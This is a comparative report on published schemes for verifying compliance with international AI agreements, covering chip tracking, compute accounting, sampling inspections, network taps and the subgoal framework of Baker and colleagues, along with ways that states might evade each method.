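# Published taxonomies of what to verify in international AI agreements: a comparison

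## What a verification target is and why researchers classify them

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verification as any process by which member states of an international agreement can assess each other's compliance. States want it because few will accept limits that a rival can secretly ignore. Harack and colleagues liken this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. They credit new ways of checking missiles with helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Verification became a practical question for AI in July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter covered by Fortune (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing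 AI progress.

A verification target is something about which the parties to an agreement must establish facts. An AI agreement might restrict the making of chips, the size of a training run, the data that goes into it, or what a company does with the finished model, and each restriction calls for different evidence. The usual model for verification is nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military ends. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one for their use in AI. Nuclear inspectors can build much of their work around fissile material, which they can weigh and seal, but AI has no single object of that sort. Since 2023, researchers have published several ways of dividing AI development into verification targets, and their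 categories do not match.

### From chip factory to deployed model

AI development starts with specialised chips that do the large volumes of arithmetic modern AI needs. Companies design, fabricate and test these chips, and buyers install them by the thousand in data centres with heavy power supply and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes clusters of tens of thousands of chips drawing up to dozens of megawatts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers gigawatt-scale sites and cites about four months as the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre.

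A developer trains a model in a data centre by running an algorithm that works through a large body of data and adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network performs well. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one calculation on decimal numbers). The trained model is in practice a file of weights, which can be copied or stolen. The developer refines the model, tests what it can do and then deploys it, which means running it to answer requests. By 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, deployment already used most AI computing, although a single copy of a model might need only a few dozen chips.

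Research happens alongside all this and sometimes needs little hardware. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose inventors in 2017 used about as much data and computation as had been available before.

Seven verification targets cover the whole path.

| Verification target | A fact the parties may need to establish | A rule that would raise it |
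|---|---|---|
| Chip production and supply | How many AI chips a factory made and who received them | A cap on making or buying AI chips |
| Location of chips and data centres | Whether a site holds the chips its owner reported, and whether other sites exist | A duty to register every large cluster |
| Use of chips | What a cluster computed in a given month | A ceiling on the FLOP in one training run |
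| Training data | What a developer fed into a model | A ban on certain biological sequence data |
| Algorithms and research | Which methods a team is using or inventing | A ban on some lines of AI research, whatever hardware they need ("restricted research") |
| Model weights and capabilities | Who holds the weights, and how the model does in tests | A test for weapons-related abilities before release |
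| Deployment | Who runs the model, at what scale and for what purpose | A halt to mass use of a model that failed its tests |

Other lists group verification targets differently. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists whose views are not necessarily the UN's, has five headings for what a party could verify: compute capacities, protocols, data usage, location, and use in a particular industry. It has no separate heading for chip production, and none of its headings covers research.

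### Rule, observation and source of evidence

Lists of this kind are hard to compare partly because they mix different kinds of things. A single list may include training data, which a rule restricts; power consumption, which is something to measure; and whistleblowers, who supply evidence about power consumption or anything else.

Suppose two states agree that nobody will train a large model on certain biological sequences, for fear of helping weapon-makers. Stored data takes up so little space that an inspector is unlikely to find it by walking through a building. However, chips have to pass data and intermediate results to one another during training, and the inspector can intercept this traffic with a network tap that both states have examined beforehand. The inspector's software then compares the recorded traffic with the training run the developer reported, and tests the reported dataset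 for the forbidden sequences. The rule therefore concerns data, but the inspector checks it by observing chips, using evidence from a tap. Alternatively, an engineer who helped assemble the dataset could report the sequences to the inspectors, who would then not need to observe the chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss both routes in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and neither is sure to work. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the job its owner claimed, which they list as an open technical problem. They consider a rule on 90% of a large model's training data within the scope of their methods, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of forbidden data and very little computation.

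A verification mechanism is any method or device that supplies evidence about a target. On-chip mechanisms are functions built into AI chips. Off-chip mechanisms are separate devices around the chips, such as taps and power sensors. One mechanism often serves many rules, which is the practical reason for distinguishing rules from observations. Baker and colleagues examine rules on safety testing, public disclosure, sharing models between countries and limiting military models, and conclude that much of the work is the same for all of them. In each case, the verifier finds out which models, data and code a developer used, then runs whatever test the rule requires. Verifying compliance with a rule does not show that the rule is a good one. For example, a party may be able to prove that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit even if no one knows whether that limit keeps the world safe.

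### Provers, Verifiers and declarations

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover is the party that tries to show it complies, and the Verifier is the party that checks. A Prover may be a company or a government. A Verifier may be a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces, or a third party such as the IAEA. Under many agreements, a state would have to be both Prover and Verifier at once.

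The process normally begins with a declaration, in which the Prover reports facts about itself. In the system that Baker and colleagues propose, organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they used them for. The declarations of use include model weights, training data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues want the declarations to pass through technology that lets the Verifier test the material without being able to read or copy it. A party's declared compute is the chips and uses it has reported, and its undeclared compute is everything it has left out.

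A declaration can fail in two quite different ways. Imagine a company that declares one cluster of 20,000 chips and one training run of three months. To check the declaration's accuracy, the Verifier asks whether that run took place as described, for instance whether the declared code and data really lead to the declared weights. To check completeness, the Verifier looks for omissions. Perhaps the same chips spent a fortnight on a second model, or perhaps the company has another building. Every line of the declaration could be true and the violation could still be sitting in the building nobody mentioned. (A declaration may also be accurate, complete and damning, if the company honestly reports a run that breaks the rule.)

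Completeness seems the harder problem, because the Verifier has to rule out the existence of things nobody has declared. States can find most large data centres without the Prover's permission by using satellite imagery and similar outside monitoring, known in arms control as national technical means. However, Sastry and colleagues caution that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility. Arms controllers would call this hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centres that are capable of a violation and that the Verifier does not know exist. Imagery also reveals very little about what the chips in a building are computing, so Harack and colleagues give outside monitoring a supporting role. It makes leaving a site out of a declaration riskier, but the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation to learn the details of the computation.

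To verify completeness, Baker and colleagues rely on compute accounting, in which the Verifier tries to show that permitted activities explain all large-scale use of chips, leaving none for a violation. They define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This is a compute threshold, the amount of computation or hardware above which an agreement's rules apply. The accounting deliberately excludes smaller activities.

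### Why most schemes start from chips

"Compute" means computing power and the chips that supply it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives four reasons to start verification with compute. It is necessary, because leading AI models require huge amounts of it, and the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large-scale development takes physical clusters, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. It is excludable, because whoever controls the hardware can keep others from using it. It is also quantifiable, in operations per second, memory or the number of connected devices. The Board adds that the industry is concentrated (TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips), so a verification system would need the consent of fairly few players.

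Sastry and colleagues had set out most of this a year earlier, and at greater length. They treat the importance of compute as a separate argument and name four properties that make governing it feasible: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Much of their reasoning contrasts compute with data and algorithms. While one developer's job occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and the chip's holder can cut off a user by unplugging a cable. Once somebody has downloaded a dataset or a paper describing an algorithm, further copies cost almost nothing, and deleting the original does not remove them. Their historical example is RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s.

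Quantity matters because rule-makers can set numerical thresholds. The US executive order of October 2023, for example, required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. For hardware, researchers often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

Sastry and colleagues also scored the ingredients of AI against their four properties. Compute scored high on all four. Data and algorithms scored low on detectability but medium on excludability, which is higher than their text suggests, since they describe restricting access to either as "much more difficult" than restricting access to chips. The scores are their own judgements rather than measurements, but the ordering is plausible. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering what else a Verifier could account for. They argue that electricity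 has too many other uses, and that stored data and algorithms leave too small a physical trace.

These reasons support collecting evidence at the chips much more strongly than they support making chips the subject of the rule. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under an agreement that caps the computation in a training run, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues conceded in 2024 that spreading training over many data centres might also undermine detectability.

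### Which schemes, and what they mean by "layer"

Each scheme divides the field on a different principle. Those from 2023 and 2024 follow the chip supply chain, the access inspectors need, or the goal of the policy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, for example, separates methods that need little or no access from those that need the suspected state's approval and those that depend on rules for advanced hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work from three example policy goals. Baker and colleagues begin with the claims that a Verifier must check, which they call subgoals. Anka Reuel and colleagues sort by stage of development, and Harack and colleagues sort by type of agreement, with five families ranging from sharing knowledge to regulating AI jointly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute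 (MIRI), a research nonprofit, treats research, like chips, as something to verify. Because the principles differ so much, it is easy to see when one scheme includes an object that another omits.

Researchers use "layer" and "stack" in different senses. Sastry and colleagues use "layer" for a part of a neural network. Baker and colleagues use it for a set of similar mechanisms that together could verify compliance from end to end, and they propose six. Harack and colleagues use "stack" for the technology in and around a data centre, while Baker and colleagues also speak of a stack of verification layers. From here on, this report uses "layer" only in Baker and colleagues' sense and calls a part of the development process a "stage".

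Many of the same people contributed to these schemes. Miles Brundage co-authored the papers led by Sastry, Harack and Baker, and Lennart Heim co-authored two of them. Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the expert roundtable that informed the UN Board's brief, which also cites Sastry and colleagues. Because of this overlap, when several of these documents agree that compute is the place to start, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had reached the same conclusion.

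## The first schemes, 2023 to 2024: by supply chain, by inspectors' access and by policy goal

In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification*, an early set of proposals for inspecting military AI. The schemes that researchers still build on date from 2023 and 2024. They mostly cover the training of large models and draw freely on one another, but each divides the problem differently.

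### Chip, data centre and supply chain

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022.) His scheme is meant to leave consumer devices alone and keep each developer's models, data and settings confidential. It sorts the work by whether it happens on the chip, in the data centre or along the supply chain.

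Shavit wants a chip's firmware, the basic software that its maker installs, to save a snapshot of the weights in memory every so often. An inspector who arrives in June could then check what the chip was doing in March, even though it is now running something else. The chip can keep the snapshot as a hash, a short string of characters computed from the weights, which identifies them without revealing them.

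A hash shows the inspector that certain weights were on the chip in March, but not what data or how much computation went into training them. The developer must therefore also keep a record of each training run at the data centre, with the data, code, settings and a series of saved weights called checkpoints. The inspector asks for the record of the run that produced the hashed weights. To test it, the Verifier repeats a short stretch of training from one checkpoint, using the declared data and code, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If it does, and the weights fit the hash, the Verifier knows how the developer made the model and can apply the agreement's rules, whether on FLOP, data or training method. If the developer has no record that fits, the inspector has probably found a hidden run.

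This procedure would miss hidden capacity, so Shavit also wants to track chips along the supply chain to give the Verifier a list of chips to inspect. Without the logs, the list would show who owns the chips but not what the owners did with them.

Repeating stretches of training is probably the hardest part to arrange between rival states. It exposes the developer's secrets to the computer used, so both sides have to trust that computer. Scher and Thiergart later called this "a tall order", and in 2024 they estimated that the method was one to five years away.

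### How many chips to inspect

Inspecting every chip in a large country would be hopelessly slow, so Shavit relies on random sampling. A big training run occupies many chips, and each of them carries a trace of it, so one such chip is enough to expose the run. If a share f of all chips took part, and the inspector examines n chips at random, the chance of missing every one of them is (1 − f)^n. In simplified form, a Verifier who wants to catch the run with probability p needs

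n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f), where f = H / (C × r × T).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, H is the run's total FLOP, C is the number of chips in the country, r is the number of FLOP one chip performs per day, and T is the number of days the run lasts.

Shavit calculates that detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 100,000 H100s would take 771 inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days, which covers less than 1% of the chips. A rough check gives a similar answer. An H100 at full speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of this size spread over a year would need a little over 300 chips, or 0.3% of the total. 771 random inspections would have about a 9% chance of missing all of those chips. Real chips run well below full speed, so a cheater would need more of them, which makes the run easier to find.

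The formula also implies that a cheat should use few chips for a long time. Detecting a training run ten times larger takes about a tenth as many inspections, whereas detecting a run of 10^23 FLOP would require the Verifier to inspect most of the country's chips. Sampling therefore suits an agreement with a high compute threshold much better than one with a low threshold.

The calculation assumes that every participating chip logs the run, that nobody can doctor the log, and that the inspector samples from all the chips in the country. The last assumption is the weakest, because smuggled chips would never be in the sample, however many inspections the Verifier carried out.

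### What nuclear arms control offers

Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, was working on the same problem at the same time. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), he asked whether states had ever accepted anything as intrusive as the checks Shavit proposed.

States have verified nuclear treaties in three different ways. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check those declarations. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, counted each other's missiles and bombers, at first by satellite and later also by on-site inspection. To verify test bans, a network of about 300 sensor stations detects the acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion.

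Baker uses the same accounting method as the first two systems, in which inspectors check what a state has declared. Even a false declaration helps, because a state that must list its missiles base by base has to lie in much more detail, and a visit to one base might expose the lie. In an appendix, he applies this method to cutting-edge chips and divides the problem into detecting three kinds of evasion: getting chips to undeclared locations, hosting them there, and tampering with the design of chips at known locations.

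He also uses nuclear history to answer political objections. AI companies may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but he points out that the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. To those who worry that inspectors will expose secrets, he replies that states have accepted inspectors close to very sensitive facilities. He roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear non-proliferation, provided the rules cover only compute-intensive development in data centres. He recommends starting with a limited system and extending it when there is the political will, as happened when nuclear inspection grew from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

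Much of the physical technique of nuclear verification does not carry over to AI. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot by using tape measures, tipping a can to feel its weight, or wiping a surface for stray particles. Chips leave no such residue, and a training run sends out no shock wave for distant stations to record. An inspector who has counted the chips still does not know what they computed, so Baker's scheme needs verification mechanisms on the chips themselves. He refers to Shavit's work for these mechanisms and makes developing them one of his two main preparations.

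*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes this difference further, arguing that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, while AI has no equivalent for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate the inside of a neural network into concepts people understand, does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. This objection is serious for any rule about what a model can or will do, but it matters much less for Baker's chip accounts, since two experts can count the chips in the same rack and agree on the number.

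Baker's most useful evidence is the record of past failures. The strongest system of each type has no known major failure, but it faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. IAEA safeguards originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection. Governments responded by greatly strengthening the system, including by giving inspectors wider powers to visit undeclared sites. This suggests that an AI regime confined to declared data centres would repeat the mistake of the original IAEA safeguards.

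### Ten methods sorted by the cooperation they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, which Akash Wasil and three colleagues published in 2024, starts from two violations, unauthorised training (such as a run above a FLOP limit or without a licence) and unauthorised data centres (such as one that exceeds an agreed size). Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods of detecting these violations by the cooperation each needs. Five are what they call national technical means, three depend on access to sites, and two depend on rules for hardware.

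| Cooperation needed | Method | What the Verifier could learn | A way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Remote sensing | Whether a building has the cooling equipment and heat of a large data centre | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Little or none | Whistleblowers | What insiders know about a secret site or project | Keep the organisation small and secretive |
| Little or none | Energy monitoring | Whether power use suggests a large cluster | Put the data centre in a power plant |
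| Little or none | Customs data analysis | Whether chip imports exceed what declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Little or none | Financial intelligence | Who is making large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Access to sites | Data centre inspections | How many chips a site has and what their logs show | Hide hardware or doctor the logs |
| Access to sites | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes, and whether they have the required features | Hide production capacity |
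| Access to sites | AI developer inspections | What code a developer runs and what worries its staff | Hide code, or move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Rules on hardware | Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Modify the chip or fake its location |
| Rules on hardware | Chip-based reporting | Whether a chip is doing something the agreement forbids | Alter the firmware, or spread training out in sophisticated ways |

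This arrangement is practical for a government that does not know how far the other side will cooperate. If a state expels the inspectors, its rivals can still use the five methods at the top. Those methods are good for detecting buildings, purchases and electricity use, but Wasil and colleagues concede that they are limited when the violation is in software or when a state tries hard to hide it.

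The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Whistleblowers supposedly need no cooperation from the suspected state, but Wasil and colleagues recognise that the state might stop employees from contacting anyone. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, and these require access. Energy monitoring can mean obtaining grid data through espionage or installing meters, which would presumably need permission. Inspectors can establish the size of a data centre by visiting it, but to detect a forbidden training run they would probably need chips that log their own activity, which fall under the hardware rules. The amount of cooperation needed therefore depends on how the Verifier uses a method and what the Verifier wants to learn.

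The number of methods also varies slightly within the same paper. A summary chart gives twelve. The table of limitations also has twelve, because it adds national intelligence services and splits chip-based reporting into two. The difference is minor, but it shows that comparing taxonomies by their number of categories would be a mistake.

Each method has a precedent, though some are closer than others. New START, the US–Russian treaty that provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, is a close precedent for data centre inspections. The closest precedent for chip-based reporting is a line of Nvidia graphics chips whose firmware and drivers detected when a customer was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This precedent is weaker because Nvidia was enforcing a product policy on customers, while a treaty body would face a state that controls the building, employs the engineers and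 can take the chips apart.

Wasil and colleagues describe their list as an initial step. They leave for later work how to detect forbidden deployment and how to check that developers run required tests on their models, both of which would fall outside the two violations they cover.

### Three policy goals, and access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, start from the goals an agreement might have. They work through three: locating AI compute, showing that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and establishing that the results of a model evaluation (a test of what a model can do) are authentic. They do not claim that a treaty should adopt these goals, which they chose mainly to show the range of available methods.

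They assume that a state would be willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. Verification should ideally make cheating many times more expensive, for example by making a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long. This standard rules out some shortcuts, such as monitoring a chip's power consumption to tell training from ordinary use of a model. A state could disguise its training by making it perhaps 20% slower, a delay it could easily tolerate.

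Much of the technology that would satisfy this standard did not exist in 2024. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for it. Their argument is most convincing for locating chips. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to resist a state attacker were at least two years away. In the meantime, given permission and staff, inspectors could use existing technology to check a random sample of chips in data centres against a register and install cameras to see that none leave.

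The same exchange is possible for the use of chips, but with a greater risk to secrets. A future security processor beside each chip might confirm that the chip is doing permitted work without revealing anything else. Until one exists, inspectors could read the code running on the chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that the code and weights might by then be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

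They therefore look for arrangements that need access to the building but little or no access to the code. In one, inspectors read the code once while measuring power draw and network traffic. Afterwards they watch only the measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes.

Another arrangement limits the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs usually split the data among many groups, which must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each group has calculated for the model's weights. A finished model answering questions in text sends out little more than the text. If inspectors divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups, the chips can still serve customers but can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors can verify the arrangement by looking at the network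 equipment and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the best options if governments need verification soon, though it may obstruct permitted work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

Access helps least with evaluations. An inspector may be able to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer deploys, if the hardware is secure enough. But researchers still don't know how to bring out everything a model can do, and physical access to the computer doesn't help with that.

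For the first goal, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, whereas fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Several small sites may also be able to train one model together. Scher and Thiergart accept that a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Wasil and colleagues, by contrast, treat unauthorised data centres as one of the two main things to detect. The case for tracking is strong for new chips but weaker for existing ones, because millions of AI chips were already in circulation in 2024 and, as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody was tracking them centrally.

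They also identify a gap in compute accounting. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer declares as 10^25 FLOP may have actually used 1.5 × 10^25. A developer could falsely claim this repetition and use the extra compute for something else. The Verifier therefore has to know how efficiently the declared work ran, as well as whether it took place.

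### What MIRI still upheld in 2026

In March 2026, sixteen months after the original report, MIRI's *Summary* restated the three goals in plainer language and changed little of substance. MIRI still recommends tracking mainly chips, arguing that many data centres don't train AI and that the chip supply chain is easier to secure. It still says governments could introduce inspections and cameras almost immediately, and still lists limiting connections between chips as one way to prevent large training runs.

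The market for inference chips, which specialise in running finished models, has grown since 2024. A country that owned only these chips might be able to show that it was not training any models. MIRI does not consider this conclusive, because a determined state might train on existing inference chips even though they would probably be inefficient for the main phase of training, if they worked at all. A chip useful for verification would have to be designed to prevent training, and commercial customers have no obvious reason to ask for one.

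MIRI also writes that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development, but an agreement that depended on reliable evaluations might have to be in force before the evaluations became reliable.

MIRI produced both documents, and the later one is an informal summary of the earlier, so it shows that MIRI still holds these views but adds almost no new evidence for them. It also omits most of the original's estimates of how many years each technology would take. Someone who read only the summary could easily underestimate how much longer it would take to develop a chip that can withstand a hostile state than to put a camera in a data centre.

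### One violation under four schemes

Suppose a state has joined an agreement that limits training runs. It buys 6,000 chips through front companies, spreads them across twelve warehouses and trains a model well above the limit.

In Shavit's terms, the supply chain has failed, and the logs and training records are useless because no inspector will ever ask for them. Dividing safeguards by place shows clearly which ones depend on others, but it shows much less about politics. The scheme classifies this failure the same way whether the state welcomes inspectors or refuses them entry, although the Verifier's next step would be quite different.

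Baker would recognise the undeclared facility as an old problem and could point to powers that governments gave nuclear inspectors after Iraq. The nuclear comparison supplies tested procedures and some idea of what states will tolerate, but it also makes the regulated quantity seem more stable than it is. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires, so 6,000 chips might be harmless in one year and more than enough a few years later. Baker mentions this and would want thresholds to change with it, but nuclear accounting offers little experience of a material that becomes more potent in storage.

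In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, the state has defeated the goal of locating compute. It has therefore also defeated the goal of ruling out large training runs, since that goal covers only known compute. Starting from goals shows that the second depends on the first, and it keeps attention on what the parties wanted to know. But a target outside the chosen goals gets only brief treatment. If the twelve warehouses were running a finished model instead of training one, the report would be less useful. Scher and Thiergart discuss monitoring every copy of a model among other possible goals, call it difficult, and suggest keeping the weights under strong security in closely watched data centres.

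Wasil and colleagues would count both of their violations in this case, and their sorting shows which methods a rival government could use without permission. It could look for unusual chip imports, trace the front companies' payments or hope for an informant. Their heading of unauthorised training groups limits on FLOP, data and algorithms together, although breaking a FLOP limit leaves physical traces that breaking a ban on certain data does not. If the rival government tried all ten methods and found nothing, the list would not help it decide whether finding nothing was good evidence of compliance or whether the warehouses had escaped notice.

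## Baker et al.: four claims to check and six independent ways to check them

A search that finds nothing is evidence of compliance only if it covered every way of cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore start with what a Verifier must establish before calling a state compliant, and then choose their methods. RAND, a US policy research organisation, released their study in July 2025 as a working paper, without formal peer review or professional editing, but they had tried out their ideas in 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security and chip hardware.

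No later version seems to have replaced the 2025 text, which two 2026 papers cite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reprints its central diagram, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares its proposals with those in seven other documents.

### Four places where a violation could be

Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's two questions about a declaration, whether it is correct and whether it is complete. They split completeness in two and added a check on the properties of whatever the developer declares, which gives four subgoals.

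| Subgoal | Claim the Verifier checks | A violation that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of chips took place as described | A developer declares one training run and carries out another |
| 1.B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | A developer declares forbidden biological data and hopes nobody looks |
| 2.A | Declared clusters had no large undeclared uses | A company trains a second model on part of a declared cluster |
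| 2.B | There are no large undeclared clusters | A state keeps chips in a sealed room of a known data centre, or spreads them over several warehouses |

If all four claims are true, the state has not used a large amount of AI compute to break a rule, because any such violation would make at least one claim false. If the state declared the use truthfully, the model, data or code lacks a required property and 1.B is false. If it declared the use falsely, 1.A is false. If it did not declare the use, the chips belonged either to a declared cluster, which makes 2.A false, or to an undeclared one, which makes 2.B false. In practice, the Verifier can establish each claim only with some degree of confidence, so the conclusion is no more certain than the claims that support it.

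Baker and colleagues note one exception. Each subgoal concerns large-scale use, so a state could stay below the limit in each of several places. For example, if an agreement applied from 4,000 chips upwards, a state could secretly run 2,500 chips in a known data centre and another 2,500 in a warehouse. Neither group would reach the limit, but together they would exceed it.

Their remedy is to set lower limits for the subgoals, for instance by halving the limit each time the tree divides. The tree divides twice, so each of the four subgoals would have a limit of 1,000 chips. Any violation involving 4,000 chips must then put at least 1,000 of them under one subgoal. The drawback is that the Verifier must be able to find clusters a quarter of the size the agreement was meant to control.

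Some rules need only part of the tree. To verify a cap on how many chips a state owns, the Verifier asks for declarations of ownership and completes 2.B, since it doesn't matter what the chips are doing. If a company has promised a foreign partner access to a particular model, 1.A is enough to show that the answers come from that model. The parties need the full set when they want to know that nobody is developing or deploying a forbidden model at scale.

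### Why the Verifier counts computation

Compute accounting can help verify compliance with rules on models, data and code because training a large model, or running one for millions of users, takes a great many chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). If the Verifier can match nearly all chip-hours to declared jobs, it knows which models, data and code to test.

Baker and colleagues compare chips with five other resources by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. Specialisation matters because a Verifier who accounts for a general-purpose resource has to look into the activities of everyone else who uses it.

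Electricity is the next best thing to monitor after chips. Large data centres often have their own substations or stand next to power plants, which are hard to hide. But it would be hard to trace a plant's output to every customer, and an owner could spread the chips over many sites so that none drew enough power to stand out.

Algorithms and datasets leave too little physical trace, although the methods of leading AI companies are fairly specialised. Skilled researchers are easier to find than files, but many do other work and other people can learn their skills. Water is the least suitable of the six. Evaporative cooling uses about 1,800 to 2,900 litres an hour per megawatt, but an owner can install chillers instead, which use more electricity and hardly any water.

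These ratings are Baker and colleagues' own judgements, and they give no measurements for most of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly says that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, which favours counting chips. It adds that AI research needs relatively few chips, so counting them can reveal only a limited amount.

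The accounting itself is a comparison of two totals, which an invented example can show. A company has 10,000 chips running for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip could perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the Verifier assumes that a well-run training job achieves 40% of that maximum, a proportion known as utilisation. The company declares one training run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The run explains

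chip-hours = declared operations / (maximum operations per hour × utilisation)

= 2.5 × 10^25 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 17.4 million.

The company has to explain how it used the remaining 4.2 million chip-hours, which are equivalent to nearly 2,000 chips running for the whole 90 days.

The weak point is the assumed 40% utilisation. If the company's engineers had reached 50%, the declared run would have taken only 13.9 million chip-hours. The Verifier would still credit it with 17.4 million, and the company could use the difference, equivalent to about 1,600 chips, for something else. A cautious Verifier would therefore assume high utilisation, but then an honest company with slower software could not account for all its hours and would look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such companies technical help to reach the assumed figure. They also describe two alternative methods, estimating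 operations from the chips' power draw and checking hour by hour whether the pattern of power and network traffic fits the declared work. Neither removes the uncertainty, since actual utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90% depending on the job and the hardware.

Baker and colleagues restrict themselves to thousands of high-end chips used over several months, partly because of margins of error like this one and partly to limit intrusion. About 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a limit of a few dozen AI chips would require the Verifier to make sure nobody was collecting gaming cards. They leave the exact number open, partly because a smaller cluster can usually do the same job as a slightly larger one if its owner waits a little longer. They think it might be practical to start at hundreds of thousands of chips, which frontier developers were approaching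 in early 2025, but they accept that a frontier model might be dangerous even without mass deployment.

### Six sets of mechanisms

Each of the six layers has a mechanism for every subgoal. One relies on features of the chips, two on devices around the chips, and three on the people who work with them.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips keep signed records of what they compute | The most direct view of code and data | The Verifier may distrust whoever designed or made the chips |
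| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data that passes between chips | Engineers can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power, temperature and similar quantities | Engineers can add them to existing chips | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees decide to report a violation | Simple and well precedented | The people involved may be few and loyal |
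| Interviews | Employees give something away under questioning | Simple and well precedented | The people involved may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers | May work without the Prover's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The technical layers are much further from being ready than the personnel-based ones.

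The on-chip layer relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can make the chip sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced a model or an answer. If a Prover cannot delete certificates or prevent the chip from making them, the Verifier can use them to check claims 1.A, 1.B and 2.A. The certificates provide no information about clusters the Verifier doesn't know exist, so for 2.B Baker and colleagues rely on compliance-locked chips, which block forbidden work wherever they are.

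The analog-sensor layer combines several methods, and the sensors do only one of the four jobs. For 1.A, the Verifier uses chips it has secured itself to repeat random segments of the declared training, much as Shavit proposed, and to rerun a deployed model on a random sample of users' requests. A Prover might cheat by submitting "training" code that merely copies finished weights from a file. Baker and colleagues would make this harder by randomizing the order of the training data in a way the Verifier can confirm, and by checking that each saved version of the model has memorized its most recent training data. Too few people have tested these defences to rule out new ways of cheating.

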